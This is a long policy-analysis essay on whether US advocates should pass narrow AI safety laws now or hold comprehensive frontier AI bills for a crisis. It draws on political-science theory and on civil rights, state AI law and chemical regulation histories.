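# Passing narrow AI laws now or holding comprehensive AI bills for a crisis

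## What are the two courses, and who argues for each?

People who want the United States to regulate frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, disagree about when to press for a law. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the safety of these models or on the frontier developers that make them, though California, New York and Illinois have laws of their own. Some advocates want Congress to enact whatever limited measures can pass now. Others would draft an ambitious safety bill and hold it until a disaster makes Congress willing to pass it.

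An advocate faces this choice when a congressional office has a limited AI bill, perhaps one requiring developers to report serious incidents, with sponsors in both parties and a fair chance of passing this session. She thinks it is far too weak. She would prefer a bill with compulsory audits and an agency that can stop a dangerous release. That bill could not pass this year, but it might pass after an AI system knocked out a power grid. Her meetings, favors and staff hours are limited, and she has to decide how many to use on a law she considers inadequate.

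Supporters of acting now argue that early laws build institutions that later laws will need, that the crisis others are waiting for may never come or may come too late, and that waiting for a disaster looks opportunistic. Those who would wait reply that a weak compromise can settle the matter for years and leave no interest in passing anything stronger. In September 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might be slow to pass a law. Voters then elected Democratic majorities to both chambers in November, and more than half told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

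### Scope and timing

The debate conflates how broad AI legislation should be with whether Congress should pass it now or after a shock. A narrow measure deals with a single AI harm or imposes one limited duty, such as incident reporting or transparency. A comprehensive frontier bill sets binding safety duties for frontier developers and empowers an authority to enforce them and to stop dangerous development or deployment. Either scope can go with either timing, so there are four courses, and American AI policy has an example of each.

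| | Now | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | TAKE IT DOWN Act (law since 2025), against publishing intimate images without consent | AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed), a right to sue over hacking by AI agents |
| **Comprehensive** | FRONTIER Act (proposed 2026), with audits, incident reports and emergency orders to halt a model | Responsible Advanced AI Act (model bill of 2024), ready for a Congress that wants to act |

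Besides the two options usually debated, a narrow law now or a comprehensive law later, Congress could pass a comprehensive law now or respond to a disaster with a narrow one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, predicts a focus on cybersecurity after recent breaches by AI agents. It lists the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. If Congress responds that narrowly, an advocate who passed up a reporting law to wait for a comprehensive one would have gained little by waiting.

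The FRONTIER Act is awkward for the opposite reason, because it is a comprehensive bill that is already before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and neither chamber has passed it. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The line between acting now and acting after a shock is also blurry. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Trahan agreed to back an earlier and broader draft because the developer Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

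"Hold" is also ambiguous, because advocates use it for three kinds of conduct. An advocate can prepare a pre-drafted bill, which she writes in full, shows to congressional staff and keeps current. This takes some staff time but leaves her free to help any narrow measure that comes along. She can decline to negotiate, withholding her endorsement and her lawyers' time from the narrow bill, which then passes or fails without her. Or she can oppose the narrow bill outright, on the theory that its defeat leaves room for a better one, though that defeat can leave the country without a law. Most criticism of "waiting for a disaster" applies to refusing to negotiate and to opposing the bill, and hardly applies to drafting.

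In practice, opponents of an AI bill usually bargain over its terms rather than wait for a catastrophe. The broader draft that Trahan backed, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a safety group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected to the override, in remarks carried by ArcaMax. Two months later, the group's senior policy manager warned lawmakers in Fortune (*Congress needs an AI framework now*, 2026) not to let that same issue derail a federal framework.

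A fight over energy permits that autumn shows how such bargaining can fail. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, urged his colleagues to hold out for changes to a permitting bill because their party would control both chambers in January. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill anyway, and it went to the president, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Holding out for better terms requires enough allies to block the current bill, and AI safety groups control far fewer votes than a congressional caucus.

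### Three accounts of how policy changes

Advocates of keeping a bill ready rely, often without saying so, on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in health and transportation, asking which subjects occupied them and why. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run through government more or less independently.

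In the problem stream, people in government come to see a condition as a problem they should act on. A statistic may persuade them, or complaints about an existing program, or a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event such as a plane crash. The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists write, criticize and recombine them for years, and those that last tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with the specialists' values. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organized interests and what politicians take to be the national mood.

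Major change becomes possible when the streams meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. A window opened by a focusing event is a crisis window. The streams need someone to bring them together, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur. This is an advocate who commits time and reputation to a proposal, often for years, and attaches it to whatever problem has just caught the attention of people in power. The solution therefore often exists before the problem it is used to solve. Windows close quickly because attention drifts, the people in office change, or lawmakers pass something and feel that they have dealt with the matter.

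Jason Green-Lowe, then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety rules, wrote in 2025 that Congress had panicked in spring 2023 over warnings from prominent AI figures, but the safety movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to support one, and the opportunity was "wasted". He was raising money for a group that proposed to fill this gap, which gave him a reason to favor that diagnosis. As evidence, he points out that the framework Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal released in September 2023 was one page long, and that they never published a bill to flesh it out. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, draws a similar lesson from Kingdon and adds that a proposal should be short enough to anchor a negotiation and familiar to the relevant staff before the crisis.

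Kingdon's model supports having a comprehensive bill ready. The only reason it offers against passing a narrow bill in the meantime is Kingdon's remark that a policy window can close because lawmakers think they have already acted. The model also explains windows better than it predicts them, which makes it less useful to an advocate deciding whether to wait.

The two courses follow two sides of an older dispute. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), Charles Lindblom argued that no official can rank every goal and compare every option. He said that officials do and should compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, choose one that enough people can accept, watch the result and repeat the process. This approach, called incrementalism, keeps mistakes small and allows people who disagree about aims to agree on the next step. Lindblom did not think it timid, and argued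 in a 1979 sequel that small changes in quick succession can alter the status quo faster than a rare grand reform.

A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a review of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, made the same point with a baking analogy. The commenter counted at least 50 provisions in the bill without precedent in federal law. In the analogy, a cook who changes one or two things in a recipe can learn from the result, but a novice who invents the whole recipe gets a soggy mess and learns nothing from it.

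Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the rival account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from paleontology for species that stay much the same over long periods and then change quickly. They found that a few committees, agencies and industries control a subject for years at a time and share a favorable view of it, and policy barely changes. Then that view turns negative, other committees, courts and states get involved, their attention attracts more, and policy changes abruptly. One of their main examples was civilian nuclear power, which a federal commission and a single joint committee of Congress promoted for two decades before its reputation collapsed.

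If Baumgartner and Jones are right, an advocate should save strength for a sudden, large change in policy. Yet their nuclear case is poor support for waiting for a disaster, since the collapse it describes was well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Critics inside and outside government had spent years bringing it about. Lindblom's account also has a weakness when applied to AI, because trial and error requires enough time to try again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI can go from an amusing toy to something of enormous power in the several years that Congress may take to act.

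In both accounts, most years bring small laws or none, but the accounts differ on whether the small laws amount to substantial regulation over time. Klon Kitchen, a technology policy consultant, combined both views in one forecast. He told TIME in October 2023 that Congress would drift toward "incremental, narrow fixes", but that a serious case of AI-driven disinformation could change that.

### What a bill needs to get through Congress

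The procedures of Congress favor small bills in ordinary times, which explains much of the appeal of waiting for a crisis. In the House, the Speaker first refers a new bill to every committee whose subjects it touches, and a chair who dislikes it can decline to schedule it, so a broad bill faces more chairs who can block it. The Great American AI Act had 45 sections, on matters as far apart as schoolteachers' training, labor statistics and audits of frontier developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill, drew it from that larger text. One remedy would be a special panel for AI, but Lau and colleagues relay a report that some of the people due to lead committees in January were working to stop it because it would take subjects away from them.

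Senate debate on most bills has no time limit, so opponents can block a vote by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Democrats will have 56 in January, so they would need four Republicans for nearly any AI bill. The main exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending.

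The Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent to save time, so a single objection is enough to slow it down. An uncontroversial narrow bill can pass this way in minutes, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did in February 2025. Senators voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance the permitting bill, but two Oregon Democrats withheld consent to a schedule that would have allowed amendments, and final passage took until November 19, according to HPPR.

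The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member present and every Democrat in favor, the new majorities would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. So a comprehensive frontier bill needs either President Trump's signature or many Republicans willing to vote against him. A disaster might produce one or the other, and advocates of a pre-drafted bill are betting that it would.

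Small measures can avoid some of these obstacles by being attached to the military authorization act or the spending bills that Congress passes each year. Green-Lowe called these "essentially the only two bills that Congress must pass every year", and his group submitted fifteen AI proposals for inclusion in a single cycle. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 lawmakers from both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the defense act, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. This route suits a few pages of text that the leadership already accepts, but it would be a hard way to create a regulator.

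That effort was deliberately timed for the lame-duck session, the period between a November election and the opening of the new Congress on January 3, when departing members have little to lose and leaders want to finish pending business. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the session dies. A bill held for a crisis therefore has to be reintroduced every two years, and it needs new sponsors whenever the old ones lose or retire.

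Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and in AI it has become a condition of a deal. Congress can set a floor, which lets states go further than federal law does, or a ceiling, which doesn't. In 2025 supporters of a ceiling put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trahan released an outline on November 19 that turns this ceiling into a floor. The difference matters for timing because a modest federal law with a ceiling can leave the country with fewer AI rules than it had before.

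A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The three-year override in the Great American AI Act worked this way. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Kingdon noticed that a renewal date also opens a policy window on schedule, without a disaster. The Great American AI Act would itself have renewed an expiring 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

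### Who stands where

The clearest call for preparing a bill in advance came from a university student in an April 2026 op-ed in The Progressive. After interviewing AI safety researchers, the student concluded that existing policies cover routine oversight but not crisis response. The student noted that California requires developers to report a catastrophe within fifteen days, but that no government body can do anything about it. The student therefore asked for "prepared legislation on the shelf", ready to pass once political conditions allow.

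The same op-ed also asks for legal authority, "established in advance", to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins, with no weeks of congressional debate. These are different requests. A bill on the shelf confers no authority until Congress has debated and passed it, so a shutdown power that works on the first day has to be law beforehand. Taken at its word, the second request is for a fairly ambitious law now. (The student also calls the California and New York safety laws "proposed", though both had already passed.)

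The Center for AI Policy went furthest in preparing a text. It published its model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors and appeal more to Republicans. Green-Lowe wrote that the group wanted Congress to be familiar with the bill's ideas by the time a grassroots movement or a warning shot (an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a greater danger) moved it to act, and that the group did not aim to pass the bill in any particular year. But the group also endorsed about a dozen moderate bills, and its *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) called for simple bipartisan steps at once, including whistleblower protections.

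Chatham House, a London research institute, applies the idea of holding bills for a crisis to diplomacy. Its paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends treaty frameworks that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis, but says a crisis is not desirable.

Anthropic's 2024 essay *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act early by passing narrowly targeted rules within eighteen months, to avoid "knee-jerk regulation" later. Amodei has since come to favor broader rules. He describes the transparency laws that Anthropic supported as ways to keep options open and "tee up a fast reaction", and by mid-2026 he wanted compulsory testing and a government power to block a model's release. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* argues for passing specific federal and state laws instead of waiting a long time for a comprehensive one, which it described in 2025,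 before the FRONTIER Act and the midterm elections, as highly unlikely in the near future. Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025) speaks for campaigners who object to waiting on moral grounds: "I will never hope for a disaster."

Few of these people belong wholly to one camp. Bullock, a legal researcher, may be the hardest to place. He wants a federal frontier AI law soon and thought the Great American AI Act was the best attempt so far, but he argued that Congress should not pass it as written because the harm from preempting state law outweighed the good in the rest of the bill. He also thought a federal oversight law might be worth having even if the officials in charge did little at first, since its "statutory bones" would already be in place once there was political will.

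## What does a narrow law passed now build for later?

Bullock's "statutory bones" are an example of policy feedback, the way a law changes the interests, institutions and opinions that shape later laws. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave the standard account in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), arguing that feedback works mainly by giving people resources and incentives, and by giving them information that affects how they understand a problem. Social Security, the federal pension program, did both for retired Americans. It helped make them the country's most politically active age group, according to research by Andrea Campbell that Patashnik and Zelizer summarize in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013).

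A law requiring AI developers to report accidents pays no benefits such as pensions, so it would have to influence later laws in other ways. It might do so through an expert office, a record of incidents, working legal definitions, companies that have already paid to comply, or groups with a stake in keeping the law. A given bill may provide several of these or none.

### How one law prepares the next

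Officials who run a program learn where it fails, and they are available when Congress wants to extend it. Social Security's administrators defended the program against cuts during the Second World War, when it still had few beneficiaries. They later lobbied Congress and several presidents for Medicare, the health program for the elderly that passed in 1965. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be government engineers who can judge a developer's test results. Recruiting them takes time, and a comprehensive frontier bill passed in a hurry would need them as soon as it took effect.

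Incident records matter because much of the dispute over AI regulation is about missing evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They also argue that companies will not volunteer enough of this evidence, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put safety worries in writing.

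Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025 they credited the United States with meeting one of them, a federal AI institute. They respond to the objection that such rules gradually lead to heavier regulation by arguing that officials would go further only if the information they produced was persuasive. This is a fair answer to a legislator but will hardly comfort a developer, because a company that expects damaging information to come out has good reason to fight even a mild reporting law.

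Legal definitions can outlast the measures that introduced them. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California legislators used that number in SB 1047, their 2024 safety bill, and again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. This should help later drafters, because a threshold that covers the most dangerous models one year may miss them two years later.

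Compliance costs can turn a law's opponents into its defenders. Eric Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast that laws last longer when they lead businesses or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse. A developer that has built a reporting system and hired people to run it may want its competitors to bear the same expense. But Casper and colleagues defend their 15 goals partly by arguing that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the goals require. If so, compliance would be cheap, and developers would have little new investment to protect.

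Organized supporters are harder to get. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that when a law spreads a benefit thinly over the whole public, its beneficiaries seldom organize, because each has too little at stake. Such a law can still last if it requires a service that brings enough business to the companies providing it. An audit law, for example, would bring clients to audit firms, which would lose them if the law were repealed. A law that only requires reporting creates no comparable business.

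Narrow laws differ greatly in what they leave behind. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has the Federal Trade Commission police how quickly platforms remove intimate images. That may be worth doing, but nobody in government learns from it how to evaluate a frontier model. Patashnik and Zelizer add that Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without imposing the burdens of reform. Passing a symbolic law early gives the government nothing to build on later.

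### Evidence from climate policy

Climate researchers have studied this kind of progression more closely than anyone working on AI. Economists have long recommended pricing carbon emissions, but most governments began with subsidies and technology programs. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), argue that this order helped California and the European Union. The early programs made clean technology cheaper and created industries that wanted decarbonization to continue. They warn that the same order can leave excessive profits in private hands and lock in costly policies.

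In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) argue that a strict law following a mild one is not enough to show what they call ratcheting up. A researcher also has to identify a barrier to stricter policy, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that the stricter policy passed as a consequence. The barriers they consider are cost, opposition from established interests, weak public institutions, and other jurisdictions that decline to act. They concede that these causal links are very hard to establish rigorously in practice.

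In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) used official documents and interviews with 19 experts to examine whether early policy choices helped later tightening of the European emissions trading system and renewable energy directive. The trading system began modestly, with member states setting their own caps and giving away almost all the permits under the 2003 directive. The researchers concluded that early choices helped later tightening in both cases, particularly where a policy controlled costs, compensated reluctant parties or encouraged officials to learn from results. But they had picked what they called "most likely" cases, in a jurisdiction already known for raising its climate targets, so their study is evidence that early choices can have this effect but only weak evidence of how often they do.

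*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues, including Meckling, offers a less encouraging result. It uses a model of the American economy to compare starting with subsidies and starting with penalties. When the country started with subsidies, it still needed penalties of similar size later to reach the same long-term level of decarbonization. The model does not address the political claim that subsidies would make those penalties easier to enact. For AI, the result suggests that a transparency law may prepare the way for a power to halt dangerous models without making that power any less necessary.

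### The Civil Rights Act of 1957

Supporters of civil rights faced a similar choice in the summer of 1957. The Eisenhower administration had asked Congress for a commission to investigate discrimination, a new assistant attorney general for civil rights, power for the Justice Department to sue over voting rights, and a broader power to sue over other violations, including school segregation. Southern senators had blocked earlier bills with filibusters. To pass this one, the Senate removed the broader power by 52 votes to 38 and then added a right to jury trial for officials accused of defying court orders. Few people expected convictions, since Southern juries were overwhelmingly white. A later compromise let judges impose small penalties without a jury.

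Some supporters thought what remained of the bill was worthless. Jackie Robinson, the first Black player in modern major league baseball, sent Eisenhower a telegram opposing the bill in that form and saying he "can wait a little longer" for a meaningful one. Roy Wilkins, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, accepted it. He said a man digging a ditch with a teaspoon would be foolish to refuse a spade because nobody had offered him a bulldozer. Martin Luther King Jr. also decided it was better than no bill. Eisenhower signed it in September, making it the first federal civil rights law since 1875.

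For the first two years Robinson looked right. The Justice Department turned its small civil rights section into a full division, but the division brought only a handful of voting cases. Congress gave the new Commission on Civil Rights six members, subpoena power and a two-year term, which it then kept extending. At the commission's first hearing, in Alabama in December 1958, local officials resisted handing over voter registration records. After the registrars in one Alabama county resigned, a federal court held that the government had no one left to sue.

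The Civil Rights Act of 1960 dealt with these failures. It required election officials to keep their records for 22 months and open them to the attorney general, and it let the government sue a state when its registrars had quit. This meets the standard of Pahle and colleagues about as well as any political history could, because officials enforcing the first law ran into identifiable barriers and Congress removed them in the next one. The gain was small, though, and many civil rights advocates found the 1960 act disappointing too.

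The Commission's larger contribution was its proposals. In 1959 it recommended that the president appoint federal registrars wherever local ones refused to register Black voters. Congress chose a weaker, court-run procedure in 1960 but authorized federal examiners in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Commission also urged the government to consider withholding federal money from places that discriminated, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made this a general rule. The 1964 act also let the attorney general sue over segregated schools and public facilities, restoring much of what the Senate had cut from the 1957 bill.

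The Civil Rights Division's lawsuits, meanwhile, had proved too slow. When the Supreme Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), it noted that preparing one voting case could take 6,000 hours. Black registration in Mississippi had risen only from 4.4 to 6.4 percent between 1954 and 1964. In Dallas County, Alabama, where Selma is, four years of litigation had raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 of voting age. Congress, and then the Court, concluded from that record that the government needed to suspend literacy tests outright and send in its own examiners. By 1967, about 60 percent of Black adults in Mississippi had registered.

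The civil rights movement and the national reaction to the violence against it determined when the strong laws passed and won most of the votes for them. President Kennedy had proposed only modest measures in early 1963. In June, after police in Birmingham had turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, he sent Congress the bill that became the 1964 act. President Johnson presented his voting bill in March 1965, within ten days of the police attack on marchers at Selma. The 1957 act contributed a good share of the content of the voting provisions, but very little to the 1964 act's best-known sections, on restaurants, hotels and employment.

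The case supports a fairly specific version of the institution-building argument. The weak law gave Congress tested proposals and proof that weaker measures had failed, both of which it could use when public pressure came, but it did not bring about the strong law. Eight years passed between the two, during which most Black Southerners still could not vote. That timeline offers little comfort to an AI advocate who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

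Selection is also a problem, because people remember the weak laws that led to something more. Patashnik and Zelizer quote Campbell's complaint that feedback researchers tend to study cases where feedback appeared. As a contrast, they point to an earlier period in the same history, after the Civil War, when Congress passed strong laws to protect Black voters and relied on federal courts and the army to enforce them. The judges were often unsympathetic, the troops left the South, and senators filibustered an 1890 bill that would have put elections under federal supervision. The enforcement system did not last, though the period's constitutional amendments remained for later lawyers to use.

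### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model. They would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and undergo an annual outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and, that same month, asked three research leaders for advice on how California should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favored published safety information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

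SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of that advice. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law does not require audits. Starting in 2027, the emergency services office must publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year, which would give later legislators the kind of record Casper and colleagues want.

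New York's RAISE Act became weaker overall, not stricter, after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill as passed required developers to publish a safety plan and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million, as Salib (2025) reports in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's text. The final version drops the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk and cuts the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does add a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator.

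Salib, a law professor, had expected states to copy a well-drafted law because copying is easier than writing a new one. They did copy, but the governor of the second state used the first state's law as a reason to ask for less. Salib's own case for passing RAISE did not depend on what it might lead to. He argued that no federal safety law was likely soon, that four years is a very long time in AI, and that passing a decent law now was better than waiting for a stronger one that might never come.

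Illinois then went further than either state with SB 315, enacted in 2026, which requires annual outside audits. The enacted laws look like a ratchet, since the earlier ones required developers to publish plans and the Illinois law also requires someone else to check them.

Developers had fought SB 1047 and Governor Newsom had vetoed it. SB 53 plausibly lowered that barrier, because developers had already written and published safety plans for California, which gave auditors something to check them against and reduced the extra cost of an Illinois law. But the idea of an audit predates SB 53. SB 1047 included it, and Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, that policymakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. Illinois may simply have had a legislature and a governor willing to accept what Newsom had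 refused. Better evidence that SB 53 helped would be a developer that opposed audits in 2024 and dropped its objection because it was already complying with California's law.

For now, the state laws look more like separate bargains among people who read each other's bills than a process in which each law locks in the last and adds to it. SB 1047 also complicates the case for passing something now, because it contributed a good deal without becoming law. Later drafters reused its definitions, and its veto coincided with the request that led to an influential report. An ambitious bill that fails after debate can do some of the preparatory work, though it cannot require incident reports or provide staff. A federal law capping what states can require could also displace all three state laws, whatever has been built under them.

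### Institutions that did not last

The federal government has already reversed part of its early AI oversight. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule under that order requiring developers to report on large training runs and computing clusters, but never finalized it. The AI Safety Institute, which the department had set up in 2023 to test advanced models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new instructions emphasized voluntary agreements with companies, national security and resistance to burdensome foreign regulation.

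The Cyber Safety Review Board fared worse. Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major computer breaches, somewhat as federal investigators examine plane crashes. It published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. gabsherm counts both bodies among the institutions that might have connected safety researchers with government in a crisis.

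All of these rested on executive action, which the next president can undo. In 2024, members of Congress introduced two bills to establish the AI institute in law, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, but Congress passed neither. A statute would have kept the reporting duty in force until Congress repealed it. If it had listed the institute's tasks, it would also have made an open change of mission unlawful. This is an advantage of legislating early over relying on executive orders in the meantime. The institute did keep some of its value without a statute, since the renamed center continued to test models, including Chinese ones.

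A statute offers much less protection against neglect. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office closed, though the law remains on the books. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, also has a statutory basis, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its Democratic members. President Reagan dismissed three members of the Commission on Civil Rights in 1983, and Congress had to reconstitute it. Even if a statute had established the Cyber Safety Review Board, the board might still have had no members in 2025.

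New programs are at greatest risk in their first decade. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a study by Berry, Burden and Howell found that a program has a four to five percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially during that period. Over ten years, the chance is between a third and two-fifths. The research mostly concerns spending programs, and a small regulatory office might face a higher or lower risk. Broad support at passage doesn't guarantee that a program will last, either. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a wide margin in 1988 and repealed it about a year later, after opponents falsely told retirees that all of them would owe the maximum premium.

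Drafters can somewhat improve a narrow law's odds of lasting. Fees on developers would make an office less dependent on annual appropriations, and fixed duties to publish would make it obvious when officials stopped doing the work. Support from both parties also helps. Patashnik cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead finding that later Congresses are more likely to repeal a law passed by one party alone than one passed with the same number of votes from both parties. He and Zelizer expected the financial reforms of 2010 to suffer from their origin in a crisis, because once markets recovered, opponents could say the reforms were no longer needed. By that reasoning, a modest reporting law with sponsors in both parties may outlive a much stronger bill that one party pushes through after a disaster.

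## When does a weak compromise block a stronger law?

A modest law that lasts can also make a stronger later law less likely. Advocates who would hold out for a comprehensive frontier bill worry about this effect, called lock-in. The most direct kind is legal, as when a federal ceiling voids stricter state laws as soon as it takes effect. Other kinds depend on how people react to the new law, so they are harder to predict.

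Legislators may refuse to reopen a compromise because, once Congress starts amending the statute, either side can try to take back what it conceded. For example, Congress last revised the Clean Air Act extensively in 1990, and environmental groups have often preferred to defend the existing text rather than risk a worse one.

After passing a weak compromise, lawmakers may also believe they have dealt with the problem. Kingdon describes some policy windows closing this way. New York's governor used similar reasoning when she cited California's law as a reason to weaken the RAISE Act.

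A developer that has spent money complying with a light reporting law has a reason to defend that law and resist a heavier one. Other businesses can acquire similar interests. For example, Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm by a model they had audited, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Auditors would then have good reason to oppose any rewrite that reopened debate over their immunity.

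Finally, a mild law might reduce public support for a strong one. Psychologists have tested this, but the best-known American example of lock-in, which involved industrial chemicals, had little to do with public opinion.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate chemicals that other laws did not cover. A White House council had proposed such a law in 1971. Both chambers passed versions in two successive Congresses but could not agree on how closely the government should screen chemicals before companies sold them. Contamination scandals, including one over industrial PCBs in the Hudson River, helped push the two chambers to agree. The law looked strong because section 6 let the EPA restrict or ban any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk".

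Other provisions made that power hard to use. The EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. If a company sued, the agency had to support its rule with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts usually apply to regulations. The agency also generally needed evidence of a possible risk or heavy exposure before it could order a company to test a chemical, and often only the test could provide that evidence. Each of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there unless the EPA made a case against it.

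After ten years of work on asbestos, the EPA issued a rule in July 1989 phasing out nearly all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but they held that the law required the EPA to consider milder options and explain why each was inadequate. The EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing. The judges also faulted it for neglecting the risks of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes.

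The cost of some of the bans also bothered the judges. The EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save at most 202 lives. The court remarked that, over 13 years, toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The EPA did not complete another ban under section 6 until Congress had rewritten the law. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the agency had restricted five chemicals or chemical groups under the act since 1976. The office had already recommended changes to the statute in 1994. Congress added titles to the act on asbestos in schools in 1986, radon in 1988 and lead paint in 1992, but it left section 6 alone. Chemical companies had no reason to want section 6 fixed, and no deadline required Congress to revisit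 it. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a reform bill in 2005 and kept trying until his death in 2013.

The companies' interests had begun to change by then. In 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a law that made manufacturers supply safety data. American states were also restricting chemicals, which they could do because the 1976 act displaced state rules mainly where the EPA had acted, and it seldom had. The industry's main trade association endorsed a new federal law in 2009. Congress passed one in June 2016, after a House vote of 403 to 12. The new law dropped the "least burdensome" test and gave the EPA deadlines, and in exchange it limited what states could do about chemicals under federal review. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported.

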